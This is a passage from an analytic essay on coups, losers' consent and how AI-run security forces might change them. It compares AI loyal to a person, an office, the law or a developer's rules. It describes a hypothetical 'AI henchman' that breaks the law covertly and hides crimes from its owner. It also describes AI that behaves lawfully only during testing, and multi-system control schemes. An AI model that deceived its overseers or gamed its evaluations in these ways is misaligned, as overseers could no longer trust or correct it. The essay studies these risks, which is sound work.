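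The benefit may be narrow, however. Kim and Sudduth (2021), in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, studied institutions in dictatorships more broadly and found that they deter coups by insiders who want to replace the leader and keep the regime, but not coups meant to bring down the regime. The first kind makes up less than 38% of attempts. Elites also often manage without a fight when a dictator dies. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) found that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of the 79 cases between 1946 and 2012.

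### Secure rulers or useful rules

All the studies of dictators face a *selection problem*: rulers choose whether to have a succession rule, and those who choose one may already differ from those who don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 dictators are secure, with a 5% chance of a coup each year, and 50 are insecure, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that a succession rule has no effect, but 40 of the secure rulers adopt one and only 10 of the insecure rulers do. The rulers with a rule then face an average annual risk of 8%, and the rulers without one face 17%. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the rule cuts the risk by about half.

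The error can also go the other way if the rule halves the risk but frightened rulers are the ones who adopt it.

| | Average risk with a rule | Average risk without |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule has no effect; 40 secure and 10 insecure rulers adopt it** | 8% | 17% |
| **Rule halves the risk; 10 secure and 40 insecure rulers adopt it** | 8.5% | 8% |

In the second case, even a very good rule looks useless. No one can interpret a raw comparison without knowing which rulers adopt rules.

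Meng expected insecure rulers to designate a successor, since secure ones have little reason to. In a working paper, *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, Sharman (2023) reports the opposite. He used a machine-learning model to estimate each country's risk of a successful coup in each year from 23 features, such as its wealth, the leader's age and whether it had a ruling party. He then tested whether a country was more or less likely to have a vice president in years when its coup risk was higher. Across about 2,300 country-years in 102 autocracies, a rise of ten percentage points in coup risk was associated with a fall of 3.8 to 5.5 points in the chance of having a vice president. This is a noticeable drop, since only a fifth of the country-years had one.

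His explanation is that only a ruler who can already stop a coup can safely appoint a deputy. The deputy might plot against the ruler, and so might everyone who was passed over, because they learn that they will not inherit power once a successor is named. Robert Mugabe created Zimbabwe's vice presidency in 1987, at the height of his power, after forcing the main opposition party to merge with his own. From 1990 he used a second vice presidency to reward leaders of the party he had absorbed.

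Sharman's result suggests, but does not show, that security leads rulers to appoint deputies. El Salvador, one of his own examples, could have a different explanation. Officers overthrew the government in October 1979, the new junta suspended the vice presidency, and the estimated risk of another coup peaked at 45% in 1980. The office was lost in the coup itself, not because a ruler had judged it too dangerous to keep. Changes in coup risk also explain only about 1% of the variation within countries in whether they have a vice president, so most of that variation must have other causes.

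Frantz and Stein tried to deal with selection by using *instrumental variables*, which means finding a factor that influences whether a dictator has a succession rule but has no other connection with coups, and then using only the differences in rules that it produces. The method works if such a factor exists, but nobody can fully check that it has no other connection with coups. Their evidence therefore provides some support, but it does not decisively rule out the possibility that secure dictators adopt rules and would have survived without them. The European evidence is stronger because some kingdoms switched rules, and the researchers could compare them before and after.

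### What made succession rules work

People had to agree on who would rule next, even when there was no obvious heir. The rule that the eldest son inherits doesn't say who should succeed a king without sons. In the fourteenth century, England and France fought partly over whether a claim to the French throne could pass through a woman. A complete rule can always produce a name. Kokkonen and Sundell point out in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that the British royal family's website lists the first 24 people in line. They argue that primogeniture benefited from leaving people no choice, because the elite could predict the next ruler and had no vacancy to fight over, even if he turned out to be incompetent.

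The heir also had to expect that the rule would still favour him when the succession came. In November 2017 Mugabe, aged 93, sacked his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife to succeed him. Mugabe's age had given Mnangagwa good reason to wait, but the sacking removed it. The army sided with Mnangagwa, and within weeks he was president.

Mexico's ruling party managed 11 peaceful transfers between 1934 and 2000 with less certainty about the successor than primogeniture offered. The outgoing president picked his successor from the cabinet but kept three or four ministers in apparent contention until the last moment. This left the eventual winner little time to become a threat and the losers little time to organise. Sharman cites this as a case where some uncertainty helped. The system also depended on every president leaving after six years, so even an impatient minister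 knew how long he would have to wait.

Applying the rules exactly would have helped with some of these conditions but not others. An official who applied brother inheritance without error would have crowned the brother who murdered the king, because he was next in line. Preventing this would have required another clause, barring anyone who removes a ruler from taking his place, and somebody willing to enforce it against a man who by then commanded the army.

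AI could affect how automatic a succession is and how likely a coup is to succeed. If command of the armed forces passed to the lawful heir only when the ruler died, a prince would have little to gain by rebelling. If the ruler gave his heir control of those forces earlier, as training for office, rebellion would become more likely. If the forces obeyed a named person instead of an office, that person's death would leave them without a commander, and his courtiers could fight over control of them. AI would not solve the problem of an older heir, such as a 48-year-old brother, or persuade the people a succession rule excludes to accept it.

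### From kings to elected presidents

Much of this evidence measures how long rulers stay in power, which term limits deliberately restrict. A rule that made presidents as secure as kings under primogeniture would be disastrous for a democracy. Findings about depositions therefore apply to democracies only where they show something about how people behave when they know who the next ruler will be.

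A clear and automatic succession rule probably helps democracies too, since soldiers have to guess whom their colleagues will obey in a disputed election just as they do in a disputed royal succession. But less depends on a single succession in a democracy. Kokkonen and Sundell compare an autocracy to an arch, with the ruler as the keystone, and a democracy to a web, in which courts, legislatures and agencies keep working while one office changes hands. When a democratic president dies, generals do not usually expect to lose their jobs or their lives because of who takes over.

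The crown-prince problem is also much milder. An American vice president gains from the president's removal, but the Twenty-fifth Amendment makes removal difficult. The vice president needs a majority of the cabinet to declare the president unfit and, if the president disputes this, a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. An elected successor has even less reason to plot, because someone who wins in November takes office in January anyway and would risk losing the presidency to gain at most about eleven weeks.

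The danger now comes from the departing ruler. A president on the last day of a final term gains no more years in office by obeying the rule, while a defeated candidate may be able to run in another election.

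## Why election losers accept defeat

In 2016 John Mahama became the first sitting president of Ghana to concede defeat in an election. He ran again in 2024 and won, and the ruling party's candidate conceded the next day, before the electoral commission had announced the result. *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy* (Brown and Treadwell, 2025) describes both concessions. Mahama's return shows that a president who leaves after losing can win office again, provided the next election is fair.

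*Losers' consent* is the defeated side's acceptance that the winner may govern. In Przeworski's account, a loser complies when waiting for the next election is worth more to him than fighting over this one. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, Przeworski argues that self-interest is enough to explain compliance and that cultural explanations are very unlikely.

Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* quotes Adam Przeworski's description of a consolidated democracy, where "all the losers want to do is to try again" under the same conditions. It adds that his argument explains how such a democracy could fail. If life in opposition gets worse, or a fight becomes easier to win, a party that has always accepted defeat may stop doing so.

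### What a defeated president compares

Suppose a president has just lost, and consider only this term and the next. A term in office is worth 10 to him. A term in opposition is worth 4, because he keeps his freedom, his supporters and some seats in the legislature. He has a 0.4 chance of winning next time, and he gives the next term 0.9 of the weight he gives this one. Accepting defeat is then worth

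4 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) = 9.76.

If he defies the result and succeeds, he holds office for both terms, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. If he fails, he gets nothing. Either way, the attempt costs him 1. With a 30% chance of success, defiance is worth

0.3 × 19 − 1 = 4.7,

or about half of what he gets by leaving. Defiance pays only if his chance of success is above (9.76 + 1)/19, or about 57%.

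Loyal automated forces would raise a losing incumbent's chance of keeping office by defying the result. If he believed they made success 90% likely, defiance would be worth 16.1 and he would stay. With a vote count that everyone trusts, office would still be worth 10 and opposition 4. Such a count might lower his chance of success by making his defeat obvious to everyone, but only if he still needs other people's cooperation.

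Venezuela's election of July 2024 shows that an accurate count is not always enough to make a losing president leave office. The opposition collected official tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and they showed President Nicolás Maduro losing by about two to one. The electoral authority declared him the winner anyway, the army's leaders stood by him, and he began a new term in January 2025.

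The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| | Value of accepting defeat | Chance of success above which defiance pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 9.76 | 57% |
| **His chance of winning next time is 0.2** | 8.68 | 51% |
| **He has no chance of winning next time** | 7.60 | 45% |
| **Opposition is worth 7** | 14.38 | 81% |
| **Opposition is worth 1** | 5.14 | 32% |
| **Office is worth 20** | 13.36 | 38% |
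| **Leaving means prison, worth 0 in both terms** | 0 | 5% |

An honest count helps a little, because it protects the loser's chance of a comeback. If he expected fraud to halve that chance, the threshold for fighting the result would fall from 57% to 51%. His treatment in opposition matters much more, and a president who expects prison will fight even when he is very unlikely to win.

AI could also raise the stakes of elections by making armies more obedient. Holding office is worth more when a leader doesn't have to persuade his generals, and being in opposition is worse. Both changes give losers more reason to defy the result, even if their chance of success stays the same.

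Making defeat less painful also has limits. If defiance is certain to succeed, it is worth 18 to the president, who will leave only if opposition is worth about 9.35. That is nearly as much as office is worth, and few politicians would value opposition that highly.

### The first handover

When Przeworski told a Polish communist reformer that his party would lose a competitive election, the reformer replied that the important question was "what we would lose". A loser can't know what the winner will do to him until the winner is in power. This makes the first handover in a country's history especially risky, because nobody has seen how the other side behaves.

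Przeworski studied about 3,000 elections held since 1788. As of 2008, power had never passed peacefully from one party to another through an election in 68 countries, including China and Russia. Where it had, the first handover took nine elections on average, but the second took only 3.4 more and the third 2.3 more. He says the first is so rare because incumbents seldom lose and often refuse to leave when they do. Later handovers are more common mainly because incumbents become more willing to risk a real contest.

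Handovers also seem to protect the electoral system. Elections broke down after three handovers in Germany in 1933, after five in Chile in 1973 and after six in Italy in 1922. Przeworski found no breakdown after more than six, unless one counts the Vichy regime in France in 1940, which followed nine. He concludes that a country becomes safe somewhere between five and nine handovers.

He attributes this to experience, arguing that a party that has seen its opponents give up power has less to fear from giving it up itself. But part of the pattern would appear even if parties learned nothing from experience. Suppose that in 50 countries power has a 40% chance of changing hands at every election, and in another 50 the chance is always 4%. The first round of elections produces 22 handovers on average, 20 of them in the first group. Those 22 countries then have an average 37% chance of a handover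 at their next election, compared with 22% for all 100 countries. Their average is higher because most of them had a 40% chance from the start.

More recent cases suggest that experience with handovers is neither necessary nor sufficient for losers to accept defeat. Botswana's governing party lost power in October 2024 for the first time since independence 58 years earlier, and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the results were official. Venezuela had six handovers between 1969 and 1999, which puts it within Przeworski's safe range, but Maduro still refused to leave.

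Brown and Treadwell also report a count by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in which the rate of clear concessions in presidential elections rose to more than 60% in 2020–2024. The United States in 2020 and Brazil in 2022 were prominent exceptions.

### Presidents who never had to choose

When a president wins, nobody learns whether he would have left office if he had lost. In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone try to estimate this from 932 observations of competitive elections between 1945 and 2008. In their model, voters first decide whether to reject the incumbent, and a rejected incumbent then decides whether to step down or manipulate the result.

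The data show only whether the incumbent left office. In the model's baseline case, voters reject him with probability 0.78 and he then steps down with probability 0.69, so he leaves after 54% of elections. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 would also give 54%. To tell such cases apart, Bas and Stone assume that some factors affect only the voters' decision or only the leader's. They also add elections whose real outcome they consider clear, such as Zimbabwe's in 2008, which they code as manipulated. The estimate that voters would reject a typical incumbent 78% of the time looks high, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures.

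The table shows how several factors change the estimated chance that a beaten incumbent steps down.

| | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **The previous election led the incumbent to step down** | +23.5 |
| **Income per person is $10,000 higher** | +20.1 |
| **The system is parliamentary** | +13 |
| **Political polarization is one standard deviation higher** | −11.9 |
| **53% of countries, up from 24%, have ratified the UN Convention Against Torture** | −16.4 |
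| **The incumbent has a military background** | −22.6 |

The result for the torture convention fits the idea that leaders stay in power when leaving is dangerous. Countries that have ratified it can prosecute foreign rulers, so a former dictator has fewer places to retire safely. However, the estimate may partly reflect a shared trend, because ratifications and the number of dictators who hold elections have both mostly risen over time.

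Justice can also conflict with peaceful handovers. Punishing a president for trying to stay makes defiance less attractive. In the worked example, if failure were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 57% to 72%. But punishing him for what he did earlier in office makes leaving less attractive, and he may face both threats at once.

The size of the army had no statistically significant effect. This offers little reassurance about automated forces, because the number of soldiers is a poor guide to whether they would help a president stay in office. The result for military background is more relevant. Bas and Stone suggest that former officers have networks of supporters in the army, which make repression easier to organise. An AI force loyal to a civilian president would provide the same advantage.

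Their model also fits the data better when voters in it consider whether the incumbent would leave office if he lost. Some people who want him gone may vote for him because they fear what he would do after losing. If voters believed that the army's AI would keep a president in power whatever they did, he might win honestly counted elections and never need to defy a result.

Hafner-Burton, Hyde and Jablonski (2016), in *Surviving Elections*, find that election violence makes an incumbent more likely to win, but can also lead to mass protests that seriously harm him afterwards. Before the vote, opponents can still hope to win or can organise a boycott. After they lose, protest is the option they have left. A president whose forces would disperse any crowd has less to fear from those protests, so he might use violence more readily before the vote.

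### Protection for the losing side

Constitutions can make defeat less dangerous by limiting what the winner may do. In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) studied the world's democracies between 1975 and 2015 and divided power-sharing rules into three kinds. *Inclusive* rules guarantee particular groups a place in government, as in Lebanon. *Dispersive* rules give power to regions, as in India. *Constraining* rules limit what any government may do, for example by letting judges strike down laws or by protecting religious practice.

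Across all democracies, only constraining rules had a clear association with survival. On average, a democracy had a 95.1% chance of surviving the next five years. With constraining rules one standard deviation stronger, the chance was 97.5%, which means about half the risk of breakdown. If these risks stayed constant, the chance of surviving 30 years would be 86% instead of 74%.

The results were different in the ten years after a civil war. Inclusive rules then helped democracies survive, probably because leaders who have just been fighting want a guaranteed share of power. Dispersive rules did harm, and Graham and colleagues suggest that these rules gave regional leaders the means to challenge the central government by force. Constraining rules helped whether or not there had been a recent civil war.

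Nigeria's president, Goodluck Jonathan, conceded a close election in 2015. Graham and colleagues think he did so partly because his party expected to be able to compete again. Politicians had an understanding that the presidency would rotate between regions, and the courts had ruled against the government in several election disputes.

The study's findings are less reassuring about a president who refuses to leave. Constraining rules were associated with fewer military coups and fewer breakdowns through civil war or violent protest, but their association with fewer self-coups was not statistically significant. Inclusive rules, however, were associated with fewer self-coups. Only 37 democracies broke down in the whole period, so there are few cases of each type of breakdown, and a real effect could easily be too small to detect in them.

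Graham and colleagues mostly measured rules as written, so their study is unusually relevant to whether formal rules matter. They list Taiwan from 1975 as an example of strong constraining rules, but Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, so written rules were clearly not enough by themselves.

Stable countries may be more likely to adopt such rules, so the researchers measured the rules five years before the outcome and controlled for wealth, civil liberties and past breakdowns. They also used instrumental variables, such as a country's colonial history and the origin of its legal system. But colonial history probably affects a democracy in many ways besides its constitution.

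### Democracies already in decline

A democracy can avoid serious decline, or it can start to decline and then recover. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) studies these two outcomes separately. It uses ratings from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1, and defines an episode of decline as a sustained fall of at least 0.10.

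They found 96 such episodes in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 59 of which began after 1992. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 (23%) stopped before democracy broke down. South Korea, one of the 19, remained a democracy although its rating fell after 2008.

The 23% figure makes recovery look rarer than it is. If a court stops a president's first attempt to gain more power and the country's rating falls by only 0.05, the study does not count this as an episode. Many early recoveries would therefore be missing.

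In countries where courts constrained the executive, democracy was less likely to start declining and more likely to recover if it did. Constraints from the legislature had no significant association with either outcome. A long history of democracy was associated with both avoiding decline and recovering from it, while wealth was associated only with avoiding decline and democratic neighbours only with recovery.

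Boese and colleagues' finding on judicial constraints doesn't tell us what would happen if AI reliably enforced a court's rulings against a president determined to ignore them. The index of judicial constraints partly measures whether the government respects the constitution and obeys the courts, and a government that does so is almost by definition less likely to dismantle democracy. Boese and colleagues also make no firm causal claims. AI enforcement might work, or the president might respond by appointing friendlier judges.

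The decline has continued since their data end. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic, some of them already autocracies. It also counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

### Voters who win and voters who lose

A president can stay in office more easily if his own voters don't object. Political scientists therefore study *winners' restraint*, the winning side's acceptance of limits on its power, as well as losers' consent.

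*Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) compared winning and losing voters after 35 elections in 30 countries. Winners were 0.19 points more satisfied with democracy on a five-point scale, after controlling for the size of the party they had voted for. They were also more willing to accept a strong leader who bends the rules and to put the will of the majority above minority rights, but only by about 0.06 points each.

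The researchers expected these differences to be larger among people who strongly disliked the other parties. This was true of satisfaction, which differed by about half a point between the most polarized winners and losers, but not of views about rule-bending leaders and minority rights. Two further studies used an unexpected change of coalition in New Zealand in 2017 and a close presidential election in Chile in 2021, and also found small differences between winners and losers.

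Tomic and colleagues take this as a sign that winners are unlikely to tolerate abuses of power, which seems too hopeful. The average answer on rule-bending leaders was 2.82, close to the middle of the scale, so winners and losers resembled each other partly because neither group firmly rejected such leaders. The question was also general, and people might be more forgiving if their own president broke a particular rule. Tomic and colleagues cite research from Turkey in which polarization did widen the gap between winners and losers over expanding the executive's power.

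### Exact rules, low stakes and habit

The strongest of the three explanations is that losers accept defeat when little is at stake, because several different findings support it. Beaten incumbents leave more often in rich countries, where former politicians have other careers available, and less often where politics is polarized or retirement abroad is unsafe. Constitutions that protect losers tend to last. Each finding has other possible explanations, but it would be surprising if low stakes explained none of them.

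The evidence for habit is also consistent. Przeworski, Bas and Stone, and Boese and colleagues all find that past democratic practice predicts future practice. But they study many of the same countries and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be. None can fully rule out that whatever made the first handover possible also made the later ones likely.

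There is less evidence about exact rules. Graham and colleagues measure what constitutions contain, and Boese and colleagues measure how far governments respect them. Predicting the effect of AI officials would require comparing countries that have the same rules and stakes but apply the rules with different accuracy, and neither study does this.

All of this evidence is correlational, and almost all of it comes from countries where a president needed people to keep him in power. That need limited his chance of staying after a defeat, so stakes and habit could decide whether he tried. In the worked example, a president whose forces are certain to obey has a reason to stay even if life in opposition is comfortable and every president before him has left. If his forces are certain to refuse, defiance is worth −1, and he does better by leaving even if he expects prison.

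## AI designed to obey the law rather than a person

A defeated president has good reason to leave if he knows that his forces would refuse to help him stay. If an AI runs those forces, it will refuse only if it is loyal to something other than him. It might serve whoever holds the office of president, follow the law, or follow rules its developer wrote. These usually produce the same behaviour, because most orders are lawful, come from the right person and don't break the developer's rules.

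In a hypothetical case, the president orders the police force's AI to disperse several thousand people who are protesting peacefully outside parliament with the permit the law requires. The table compares four systems' responses to that order and to two variations on it. In the last row, the developer has given its AI a rule against using force on peaceful crowds.

| The AI is loyal to | The president orders it to disperse a lawful protest | He gives the same order the day after his term ends | Parliament bans protests, and then he gives the order in office |
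|---|---|---|---|
| **The president personally** | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| **The office of president** | Obeys | Refuses | Obeys |
| **The law** | Refuses | Refuses | Obeys, if the ban is constitutional |
| **The developer's rules** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

An AI loyal to the office would stop obeying the president when his term ended, but until then he could use it against anyone. An AI that follows the law protects the protesters only as long as the law protects them. The developer's rule protects them in all three cases, but the company that chose the rule could change it.

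*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars, makes the fullest case for AI that follows the law. The AI it proposes would work for its *principal*, the person or body it acts for, and refuse only when serving the principal would mean breaking the law. It would refuse the president's order against the protesters, but it would not arrest the president for giving it.

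That makes it much weaker than the AI guardian in MacAskill's proposal, which would enforce the constitution against a ruler. A weaker AI does less damage when it misreads the law, but it is less help against a president who has other forces. If Davidson is right that a tenth of an army can be enough when the rest stands aside, the president could still clear the square even if nine-tenths of the police refused the order.

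### The AI henchman

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with the *AI henchman*, which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. A henchman might therefore behave lawfully for years, and its record would be weak evidence of what it would do when the stakes were high and detection was unlikely.

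It would also lack some of the weaknesses that make human accomplices risky. Prosecutors could not offer it a shorter sentence in return for evidence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. It could also hide its crimes from its owner, who could then deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues think most people would not want such an AI, but they still expect a market for it because every legal limit reduces what an AI can do for its user.

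Forbidding AI henchmen requires a legal basis for finding that an AI has broken a rule. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating AI as a *legal actor*, which has duties but need not have rights. The law already does roughly the opposite for children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but that the law could reasonably require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to do so and could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder.

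Many crimes also require intent, and philosophers disagree about whether AI can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely consist of a disposition to act in ways that further some end. An AI could have such a disposition without having any experiences.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that existing law has room for legal actors of this kind. A Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, but it has its own tax number and assets, people can sue it, and it needs a regulator's approval to operate. An AI could similarly have money set aside for fines and a licence that a regulator reviews after any major retraining.

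Some scholars at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge worried that blaming the AI would draw attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues would guard against this by giving developers and users a separate duty to ensure that their AI follows the law. Other participants doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an AI had broken the law unless it had some rights, such as a right to appeal. The workshop's organisers, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), accept this point in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, though they think AI could manage with far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

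### Why government is the urgent case

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far to regulate private AI, but much more confident about AI that exercises government power. Governments are hard to sue, so the law relies heavily on individual officials' fear of prison or personal liability, which an AI would not share.

One of their examples is a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. A warden who wants to punish the prisoner forges a note from the prison doctor, and the pharmacy stops the medicine. In an American state prison, the prisoner could sue the warden for violating their constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden forged the note, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

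In another example, a president losing her 2032 re-election campaign orders military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have immunity for some official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the immunity might cover an order like this, though other lawyers dispute her reading. If she is right, the threat of prosecution would restrain only the people who carried out the order, and replacing them with AI agents would remove that restraint.

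O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test AI agents before giving them sensitive jobs, and to reject any that do not reliably follow the law. Courts could also set aside official decisions made by an AI henchman. The government's AI agents could refuse to work with agents that had not passed the test, and Congress could require the government to run its AI on chips that support only certified agents.

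A simpler policy would be to keep AI out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on this policy but give three reasons to doubt it. The public would lose the benefits of faster and cheaper services, officials may need AI to supervise the AI that companies build, and rival countries might use AI in their own governments anyway. The last reason is weaker for a prison or a tax office than for an army, because a foreign power gains little if the United States keeps human prison wardens.

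### Which laws, and whose reading of them

An AI that tried to obey every law to the letter might withhold medicine in an emergency because a form lacked a signature. Laws often assume some leniency, and the workshop report notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They might let an AI take some legal risks, and would concentrate on the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and the basic law on injuries to others. Those laws would usually cover the orders that matter most in a self-coup, such as an order to arrest lawmakers before a vote.

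The core still contains vague rules. Suppose a statute lets the police remove "obstructions" from a public road, and the protest has spilled onto one. The word could cover a crowd, but the legislature may have been thinking of fallen trees and abandoned cars. A designer has to decide whether the AI should follow the ordinary meaning of the words or the statute's purpose. The laws of war are even harder to apply, because they require commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. The workshop report points out that a weapon with too loose a standard would kill civilians unlawfully, while one with too strict a standard could leave allied soldiers undefended.

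An AI could judge whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. This ties its judgement to people with the authority to settle the question. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the AI count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these affects whether the act is legal. But many rules that bind a government never reach a court, so for those the AI would have no ruling to predict.

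The American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002 that office advised that interrogators could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. An AI that accepted the office's advice would have complied with an order to do so, and a president could make almost any order look lawful by finding a willing lawyer. But rejecting the advice might intrude on a power the president legitimately has. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI should accept such interpretations, and law-following AI will do little to restrain a president until someone answers that question.

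Giving courts the final word creates a different risk. If every government AI changed its behaviour whenever one judge reinterpreted a law, that judge would have extraordinary power, and any mistake would affect all those systems at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

### When the law itself is unjust

Law-following AI offers the least protection against a ruler who can change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a developer's values partly because, in a republic, it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. It also comes from a short list of recognised sources, and courts can settle disputes about it. Hernandez Delgado replies that laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups.

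In Germany in 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. The Weimar constitution allowed such decrees, and the police used this one to arrest thousands of the government's opponents. An AI police force that followed the law would probably have made many of the same arrests.

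Hernandez Delgado also argues that following the law cannot replace having good values. An AI that follows only the letter of the law may satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. To follow the spirit, it has to judge what the law is for, which requires moral or social reasoning and brings back the disagreements the law was supposed to avoid.

The second half of this argument is overstated. Finding out what a legislature was trying to achieve is different from deciding what is right. A historian can explain the purpose of a law she detests, and an AI could do the same without adopting its developer's politics. People would still disagree about what some laws were meant to achieve, but courts already handle disagreements of that kind.

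That reply does not help with laws whose purpose is oppressive. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that the law should be the only limit on AI besides obedience to its user, and they leave room for AI to reason about morality. A constitution can also help if it protects certain rights from ordinary legislation, because the AI could then refuse an order based on an unconstitutional statute. That protection would disappear if the ruler controlled the constitutional court.

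### Obeying the law only during the test

Hernandez Delgado's most serious objection is that an AI might learn to appear law-abiding only during testing. A government would then certify a system that broke the law once deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee lawful behaviour. Hernandez Delgado argues that training an AI to follow the law is no easier than training it to follow any other standard, and cites experiments in which models broke clear instructions that conflicted with their goals.

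This weakens the case for trusting law-following AI, but AI that follows developers' rules or is loyal to a person is open to the same problem. Law-following AI may be slightly easier to test, because testers can use the huge number of cases that courts have already decided. However, the workshop report notes that published judgments often leave out part of the reasoning behind them, and a test built for one country may be useless in another.

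Hernandez Delgado proposes a standard test that would measure how often an AI refuses unlawful requests and how often it wrongly refuses lawful ones. The test would include long conversations and attempts to trick the AI. Regulators would repeat it after major updates, monitor the AI at work and withdraw its licence if necessary. Societies treat people in much the same way, relying on police and courts because some people will break the law. The comparison is less reassuring when the AI is the police, because a regulator can enforce the withdrawal of an armed force's licence only if somebody else is strong enough to make it stop.

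### What developers tell their models

Developers already write rules for their models, and two leading companies have published theirs. These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude might not always behave as intended.

As Abiri notes, Anthropic tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. Its reason, much like Forethought's, is that AI could replace the people a power grab needs. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether others can hold them to account and whether they are acting openly. Breaking the law counts against them, but Anthropic also wants Claude to support checks and balances that no law requires. So an AI trained this way might refuse to disperse the protest even after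 parliament had banned it.

Anthropic does not want Claude to go much further than refusing. Claude should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it, or resist retraining, even if Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct. This is safer if the AI has misjudged the situation, because people can still correct it. But a ruler could also retrain an AI that had refused him, which Shulman wants to prevent.

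OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. One of its three stated aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* does rule out some uses, including persecution and mass surveillance, no matter who asks.

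OpenAI's approach leaves less to the model's view of what is legitimate, so outsiders can more easily predict what the model should do in cases that the rules cover. Anthropic's approach may work better in unanticipated situations, but it requires the model to make political judgements on which reasonable people differ. Both companies write the highest rules for their models and can change them.

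### Who may set the limits

Critics ask what entitles the companies to do this. An essay in Lawfare asks where the power to confer constitutional authority lies, and why Anthropic wants to give its product legal and philosophical legitimacy. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve changes. He thinks it is too early to make changes difficult, because the document is at best a second draft. Keeping the rules easy to change is reasonable for an experimental product, but a country could not safely let its police depend on rules that a company can revise so easily.

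Companies can also misjudge what the public will accept. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Google had wanted more variety but said it had not intended this result. O'Keefe and colleagues use the case to explain why people distrust values chosen by a small group of developers. Legal limits avoid part of this problem because voters can replace the lawmakers who set them.

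In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for the freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose. This is narrower than the demand some people fear governments will make, for AI with no limits. Law-following AI looks like a natural compromise. The company would give up limits that go beyond the law, and the government would lose only the ability to give illegal orders, which it has no right to give.

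The compromise would leave two disagreements unresolved. The first is over dangerous uses that are lawful, or that no court has clearly forbidden. American agencies, for example, have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into detailed records of millions of people's lives. The second is over who decides what is lawful. If the Pentagon's own lawyers have the final say, the AI would enforce the government's own interpretation of its powers.

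A legislature has a much better claim than a company to write the rules that limit government. But legislatures are slow, and the president's party may control them. Developers' rules are therefore a useful backstop, especially narrow ones, such as a ban on using force against peaceful crowds, which leave the company little room to impose its politics.

### Dividing command

All of these rules are safer if no single AI system or person controls the whole force. One approach is to buy AI from several providers and require their systems to agree before any of them uses force. Suppose each system wrongly obeys 2% of illegal orders and wrongly refuses 2% of lawful ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

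| Systems that must approve an order | Illegal orders that go through | Lawful orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| **One system alone** | 2% | 2% |
| **Both of two** | 0.04% | 4% |
| **Any two of three** | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| **All three of three** | 0.0008% | 6% |

Requiring unanimity makes illegal orders very unlikely to succeed, but it also blocks lawful orders more often, which could be disastrous in a war. Requiring a majority of three systems reduces both kinds of error to about one in 850. The benefit shrinks if similar training gives the systems the same flaws.

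A vote also requires some way to enforce the result. If one provider's AI controls a drone and ignores the other two, their votes have no effect. The drone would need a physical lock that opens only when two systems approve, or the other systems would need the power to shut the drone down. Attackers would target that shutdown power, because controlling it would let them disable the whole force.

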